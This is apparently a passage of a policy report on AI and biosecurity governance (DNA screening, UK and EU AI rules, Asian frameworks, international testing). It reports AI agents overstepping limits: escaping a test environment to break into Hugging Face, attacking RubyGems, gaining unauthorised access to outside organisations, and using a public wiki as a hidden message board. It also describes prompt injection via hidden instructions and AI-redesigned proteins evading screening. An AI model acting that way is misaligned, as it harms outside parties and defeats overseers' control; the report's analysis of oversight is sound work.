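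She also recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards. The relevant standard, ISO 20688-2, was published in 2024 and sets requirements for producing synthetic genes, checking their quality, and screening sequences and customers. An ISO standard can give companies in different countries a common procedure, but NIST's tests are still needed to show whether a particular tool works.

AI-designed proteins are the hardest new problem for screening. Existing tools check whether an order resembles known dangerous sequences, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence is much less recognizable while its function may remain the same. In a 2025 study, Microsoft researchers and their partners found that some screening tools missed many such redesigns. After the toolmakers updated their software, the tools detected, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work.

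*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder test. It divided the sequences of AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern into short fragments and measured whether four recently updated tools could still detect them. Two tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 bases without further changes. The other two did better after upgrades.

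The results suggest that the policy's 50-base minimum is technically achievable, even for some AI-altered sequences. But a tool can perform better without being reliable, and suppliers that use poor tools don't benefit from good ones elsewhere. This is a strong argument for NIST's verification of individual tools. Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the tested tools were effective but that developers urgently needed other approaches.

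Some of the researchers came from companies that make screening software or sell DNA. They had an interest in the result, but also the access and knowledge needed to fix the tools. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some AI-designed proteins, so missing a redesigned sequence may matter less than it seems. However, screening that depends on resemblance to known sequences will probably become less useful as design models improve. An alternative is to screen by predicted function, which could catch an unfamiliar toxin but would require reliable predictions and could produce new false alarms.

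### Other countries and the US bills

In October 2024 Britain published screening guidance that, like HHS's, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen sales of risky biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. Unlike the American policy, this requirement would apply regardless of who funded the research. New Zealand has also proposed a screening framework.

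International coverage matters because customers can order DNA from abroad. Hopkins argues that American purchasing rules may spread screening without a treaty, since foreign suppliers will want to keep customers with US grants. This could work for large exporters, but the rules would put little pressure on a small supplier that sells only in its own region.

Congress could close the private-buyer gap within the United States by regulating suppliers directly. The bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741 in the Senate, would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The House has a separate bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

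NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next session. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening tools, including on AI-designed sequences. The November policy requires a review only every four years, which is a long time given how quickly design models are improving. A later president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

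Large DNA companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to support a law. The White House acknowledged in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Requirements that established companies can easily afford might keep smaller competitors out, so Congress would need to consider the cost of screening as well as its coverage.

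California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements in the state. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

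## British and European standards, 2023 to 2026

Britain relies mainly on a government institute that tests models with their developers' agreement. The European Union relies on the AI Act, a law that lets it demand information from developers, order models off the market and impose fines. Both have also produced technical documents for companies to follow. A voluntary British code on AI security became a European standard in eleven months. The standards the EU ordered to support the AI Act were so late that the EU postponed part of the law.

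### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The institute's original remit included social harms such as bias, the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government intended it to be a research body, not a regulator.

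On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

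People disagreed about how much the AI Security Institute's focus had changed. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of AI, was disappointed and saw a pivot from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The change made little difference for cyber and CBRN risks, which the AI Security Institute was already testing for, but the narrower focus affected social harms. The government kept one broader concern, telling Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), it also promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and to share the research with allies.

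The renamed institute was to work more closely with security bodies. According to Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*, it would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and study criminal misuse with the Home Office. eWeek also lists as partners the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The defence laboratory gives the institute access to specialists in chemical and biological weapons, much as TRAINS does for CAISI.

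The institute has gained access to models through voluntary arrangements. Its change of name gave it no legal power over companies, which would require legislation. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but in 2025 ministers delayed the planned bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright.

Voluntary access to models depends on good relations with their developers, which can be awkward for a tester. When the government announced the institute's new name, it had just signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which made Britain a possible customer of a company whose models it tests. In DSIT's press release (2025), Anthropic promised to keep working closely with the institute on evaluations. These ties need not bias the results, and the institute has published unwelcome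 findings about Anthropic's models, including their conduct in the July 2026 cyber test.

### The British cyber code

On 31 January 2025, DSIT published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code on protecting AI systems from attack, which it wrote with NCSC. The code gives reasons why ordinary software security is not enough. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model will later read. In a consultation, 80% of respondents supported DSIT's approach, according to *New AI Cyber Security Code of Practice published* (2025), a notice for businesses in Northern Ireland.

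The UK's cyber code of practice for AI applies to developers, system operators and data custodians. If a hospital buys an AI assistant that summarises patient records, the software company that built it is the developer, the hospital is the system operator, and whoever controls the records is the data custodian. One organisation can have several of these roles. Vendors that only sell models or components come under other guidelines, according to *UK Announces ‘World-First’ Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI* (Jackson, 2025).

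Its 13 principles follow the life of an AI system:

- Design (principles 1 to 4): train staff about threats, design for security, assess the risks and keep humans responsible.
- Development (5 to 9): protect data, models and other assets, secure the infrastructure and the supply chain, keep records and test the system.
- Deployment (10): tell users what they need to know to use the system safely.
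- Maintenance (11 and 12): issue security updates and monitor how the system behaves.
- End of life (13): dispose of data and models properly.

Principle 1 of the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, on awareness, applies to all three groups, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The principle's first provision is that an organisation's cyber security training "shall include AI security content". In the code, "shall" marks a requirement for organisations that want to follow it, while "should" marks a recommendation.

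To follow this provision, the hospital would cover AI in its existing security course and revise the material as new threats appear. Doctors might learn that an outside referral letter could contain hidden text meant to change the assistant's summary. Technical staff would need different lessons, such as how to limit what the assistant can do after reading such a letter. An auditor could check the course material, the date of its last revision and who attended. The auditor could not tell from these records whether a doctor would notice a manipulated summary, so the hospital would also need to follow the later principles on testing and monitoring.

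The code covers attacks on AI, so it does little to prevent misuse of AI. A developer could meet all 13 principles and still sell a model that writes malicious software on request. The code reduces the risk of misuse mainly by making models harder to steal.

### From British code to European standard

DSIT planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments from many countries. DSIT said in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) that it would submit the code and an implementation guide to ETSI, and later update both to match ETSI's versions.

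ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It kept the national code's 13 principles and divided them into 72 more detailed principles that an organisation can track, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. A revised version, EN 304 223, became a full European standard in December 2025, and ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. National standards bodies had voted to approve it, as TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI* notes, but it was not compulsory.

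ETSI had a good start because Britain supplied a finished code and ETSI did not have to fit the text to the wording of a particular law. The code drew on earlier work, and *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, names guidelines by NCSC and the American agency CISA as the standard's other main basis.

The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation. The standard therefore does not appear to be harmonised, and following it would not bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

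### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. They cover documentation and copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Under the Act, systemic risk is risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU, including on public health and safety.

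The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of Biden's general reporting threshold. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the Act's threshold.

Under Article 55, developers of these models must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
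- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers every danger, whether a nerve agent or an attack on a power grid, in the same few sentences. It does not specify a test, a passing score or a deadline in days, so companies needed something more detailed.

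### The Safety and Security chapter

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it after taking comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and a little over three weeks before companies' duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

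A company that follows the chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risks, then identifies the risks of each model. It must consider CBRN, cyber offence, loss of human control, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and it must also look for other risks. The CBRN category covers help that makes an attack or accident much easier to cause or much more damaging. Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and the chapter's examples include automated discovery of software flaws.

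The company then analyses each risk. It collects evidence from outside the model, such as data on past incidents, and evaluates the model itself. It can use methods such as question sets, red teaming and uplift studies, but must try to find out what a realistic attacker could do with the model. It also works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

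The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote in advance. These normally include measurable "tiers" of capability, with a margin for error. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards once a model can complete a certain simulated network attack in 50% of attempts, and sets a margin of ten percentage points. If a new model succeeds in 43% of attempts, it is below the tier but within the margin, so the company would have to add the safeguards before release.

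The example is hypothetical, because neither the Act nor the chapter contains a threshold for hacking or weapons knowledge. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could treat the same score differently. The chapter is still stricter than the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, which had dropped the advice to set risk thresholds in advance.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it or hold back the model. The company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers or give access only to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff. Before release it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and it keeps monitoring the model afterwards.

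The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". A company must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in an incident that severely disrupted critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

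By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. Signing gives a company a clearer route to compliance, but not the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would provide.

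### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can now request documents, evaluate a model and demand access to it, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue before giving an order, in which a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

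Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a request for information from the Commission is more serious than a letter from a British tester, even before the Commission has found any violation.

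The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office, Cornelißen reports. The requests covered protection against security threats, outside testing, monitoring after release and copyright. Companies whose models had systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

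The office also opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on others' models. In September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

By then, several incidents involving OpenAI's systems had already occurred. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Researchers then revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted a required report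 on that attack.

The missing report exposes a weakness in the system, because the AI Office can enforce a reporting deadline only if it learns of an incident. In this case, outside researchers made the attack public. The incident also took place three months before the office gained its enforcement powers. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

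On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a possibility in extreme cases. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed requests for information at a conference in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Anthropic case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

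In November, the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are sensible, but asking questions is the mildest of the Commission's tools. It had announced no fine, restriction or recall over the incidents when the newsletter was published.

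Staffing is one likely reason for the slow pace. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while more than 30 developers received the first requests. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups, joined by politicians and researchers, urged the EU in an open letter, described in a later newsletter by Uuk, to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They noted that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, including on computing power and test results.

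### Models still in testing

Several of the incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, the duty covers the risk that an unreleased model will attack a real company.

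The Act might not cover an experiment inside a laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Act also generally exempts testing before release. Gori thinks the question is unsettled, however.

Even if the Commission is right about the duty to manage risk, its strongest remedies fit these cases badly. Nobody can recall a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. Such a restriction would address the cause of the incidents more directly than a sales ban.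 Recall is also a weak remedy for open-weight models because it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded.

### Why the harmonised standards are late

The AI Act's other large set of technical requirements applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by 30 April 2025. The topics included risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

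CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. Their committee needed national delegations to agree on subjects with little settled practice. It could not adopt existing international standards as they were, because those mostly help an organisation manage its own risks, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The work also depended on experts whose employers lent their time. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including skipping the final vote on some drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must then cite a standard before those who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

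The delay left companies facing legal duties without the standards meant to explain them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, late standards and late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment made the burden heavier than expected. The new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

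| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standards from CEN and CENELEC | 30 April 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 (target set in October 2025) |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement was meant to let companies see the standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target, companies with stand-alone systems will have at least eleven months to apply the standards. National governments were also late, and by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission about their contact points for supervision, which were due in August 2025, 高 reports.

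These delays have little direct effect on the misuse of frontier models. The high-risk cybersecurity standard, like the British code, is about protecting AI systems from attackers. A hospital's diagnostic tool would need to resist manipulation, but the standard would not test whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen. Article 55 and the Code of Practice cover CBRN and cyber offence, and the Omnibus did not postpone those duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

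### Testing without powers and powers without enough testers

The British approach has worked best at producing evidence. The institute could start testing without waiting for Parliament, and it changes its tests as models improve. Developers have let it examine unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off. European law is least clear about this kind of access. The institute's published results also help governments without such a team, including those in the EU.

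But a developer can refuse the institute access, and one that grants it need not follow the institute's advice. If a test showed that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, Britain would have to rely on the company's judgement, pressure from ministers or any general laws that applied. Voluntary access is also likely to be weakest where a government most needs it, with companies that have something to hide or distant ones that see no benefit in cooperating.

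European law covers such companies if they sell in the EU, including British ones and those that refused to sign the Code. But the AI Office still relies heavily on what developers tell it. The Code describes in detail how a company should evaluate a model, but someone outside the company has to be able to judge whether the evaluation is good. The office's safety unit has about 40 people, so it can do this for only a few models at a time.

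The two approaches could support each other. A British test result could give the Commission grounds to open its own evaluation, and the Commission could then demand what the developer would not share voluntarily. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But developers might share less with the British institute if they expected its findings to reach a regulator that can fine them. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on what the institute passes on.

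## Asian standards and joint work between governments, 2023 to 2026

European law and Britain's voluntary testing give little control over open-weight models from China. Much therefore depends on what Asian governments require of their own companies and what governments can agree on. South Korea has made safety duties binding for the largest models, while China and Japan rely on non-binding documents to address cyber and CBRN misuse.

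### China's standards committee

TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity, is China's most influential AI standards body, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, oversees its work. Companies, universities and state institutes send members to its working groups, which draft standards and take public comments. The state issues the national standards, but TC260 can publish frameworks and technical documents itself, which is quicker.

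Chinese national standards coded GB are compulsory, while those coded GB/T are recommendations. GB 45438, in force since September 2025, requires companies to label AI-generated content. GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, covers the security of chatbots and similar public services, mainly unlawful content, discrimination, privacy and the handling of training data. Neither addresses whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. As of early December 2026, China appears not to have published a compulsory standard on those abilities in frontier models.

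TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer, but it is guidance. SESEC, Europe's standards office in China, reproduces the first version in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). That version already listed malicious code, phishing and automated searches for software flaws, as well as the risk that AI would help non-experts make missiles or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 adopted version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, working with the national computer emergency response team.

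Version 2.0 treats the loss of control over weapons knowledge as a separate risk. According to Carnegie, it goes well beyond the first version on CBRN misuse, among other areas, partly in response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. The framework also includes a scheme for grading risks and, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life. Developers can use these to organise their work, but they include no test score at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model.

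In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a non-binding risk management framework for frontier models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models have since replaced those the laboratory tested.

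Official testing in China is less open. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services, but not their test results. Outsiders therefore learn about the dangerous capabilities of Chinese models mostly from research laboratories and foreign governments' evaluations, including CAISI's.

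### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's main AI law and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the law's safety duties for frontier models a world first. However, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had begun almost six months earlier.

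The duties apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Cooley (2026), an American law firm, says developers may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the science ministry on how they do so. These general duties could cover help with hacking or weapons, but they don't prescribe a test for either.

Korea's threshold equals the one in Biden's revoked executive order and is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall below Korea's threshold. Governments disagree on the threshold even though computing power is one of the easiest properties of a model to measure.

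When the ministry published the draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year on fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree* (Yoo, 2025) reports that it rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. AlgeriaTech, a news site, gives the end of the grace period as 22 January 2027 and the maximum fine as 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That sum would be negligible for a company that can afford to train such a model, so the ministry's other powers matter more. The site reports that these powers, which include inspecting companies, ordering corrections and suspending a service that threatens safety, already apply.

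### Japan's guides

Japan's AI Safety Institute published two voluntary guides in September 2024 and updated both in March 2025. One covers what to evaluate, including harmful output, security, privacy, fairness and robustness. Weapons knowledge falls under harmful output, which includes information useful for terrorism and crime, but the guide sets no threshold for it.

The second is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), for organisations that develop or provide AI systems. It explains how to plan a red-team exercise, carry out the attacks, and report and fix the problems found. The update added a worked example of testers attacking a system that looks up documents before it answers.

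A company that runs such a system can use the guide to learn how an attacker might get around its safeguards or extract private documents. The guide is less useful for testing whether a frontier model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, because that requires weapons specialists and a comparison with other sources of help.

### The international network

Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes and offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. The founding members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

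The network had run three joint tests by then. The first, in November 2024, was a trial run on one Meta model. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the second, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led in February 2025 to study whether safety results change with the language of the test. The third tested agents, and its first results came out in July 2025.

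*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third exercise. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The exercise did not cover CBRN weapons. Its main purpose was to find out how to test agents, not to rank models.

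### How language changed the results

For the part on fraud and leaks, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so no money moved if an agent tried to send stolen funds.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language, and the smaller one averaged 23%. English had a slight advantage overall, but this came from the larger model and did not hold for every type of task. The larger model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that 9.7-point difference is about 11 points, so chance could explain it.

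A low score also doesn't always mean that a model is dangerous, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly. A high score that doesn't reflect safety is more worrying. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that they were simply worse at using tools in Farsi. The team expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A government that tested only in its own language could mistake a model's poor tool use for a working safeguard.

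Many evaluations use a second model to mark the answers, which is cheaper than using people. Here the two marking models disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. A common disagreement was over agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, while some marking models passed it because the agent had not finished.

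### How the test set-up changed the results

For the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most, while rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect.

Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The affected model is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary of findings. E is probably correct, because the supporting data is in the body of the report.

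Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. It was mostly repeating unproductive steps, and doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues caution that a more capable model might make better use of the tokens.

Faults in the tests may also have lowered the scores. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The puzzles could still be solved another way, so some of these failures had other causes.

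The results also depended partly on chance. On the easier benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so two governments could report very different scores for it if they allowed different numbers of attempts.

### The US and Chinese dialogue

China is outside the network, so its contacts with the United States on AI risks go through the two leaders and their ministers. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

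Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted a channel for each government to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But as of 17 November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These gaps would matter in a case like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If an American model attacked a Chinese company during a test, the US government might consider it a contained accident while the Chinese government considered it a hostile act. An alert would help most in the first few hours, when the two governments would have no time to negotiate what counts as serious.

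Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments do not appear to have published any shared test or threshold for cyber or CBRN risks.

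### The Paris Call

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies also signed.

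The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyber and CBRN misuse. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information on serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers are to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing arrangements. A company could sign without changing anything, because the text does not specify who decides when a test is appropriate. It also sets no deadlines or common limits on acceptable risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth.

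The first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text stayed open for others to join, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta were also absent from the list. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

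### Common thresholds and secret tests

A common threshold would stop a developer from escaping safeguards by moving to a more lenient country. Governments would also know when to warn one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

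Unsettled science is one obstacle to joint work. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Secrecy is harder to overcome. Governments have good reasons to keep their tests from rivals, and sometimes from allies, because a good test of hacking ability can reveal which attacks a government fears and which methods its own hackers use. American law also restricts who may see test questions and answers about nuclear weapons.

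The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for extreme risks that cross borders, and only above a threshold of computing power and capability. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and keep control of everything else. The proposal is based on the shared standards that governments set after the 2008 crisis for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. But a government could not check another's secret test of an AI model the way regulators could inspect a bank's accounts using broadly similar rules.

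A smaller group of countries could start sooner. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that like-minded countries are well placed to set safety thresholds because they have the expertise and can act quickly, although the thresholds would have less legitimacy in other countries. Britain and the United States have already tested a Chinese model together, so some sharing is possible between close allies.

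Governments could also compare secret tests without exchanging the questions. Each could run its own test on the same few open-weight models and share only the models' ranking. Matching rankings would be some evidence that the tests measured the same ability. If the rankings differed, a common threshold would give false reassurance, because a model could pass in one country and fail in another. China and the United States could in principle do this too, but even a ranking would reveal something about what each side's testers can detect.

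## US cybersecurity guidance for AI, 2025 to 2026

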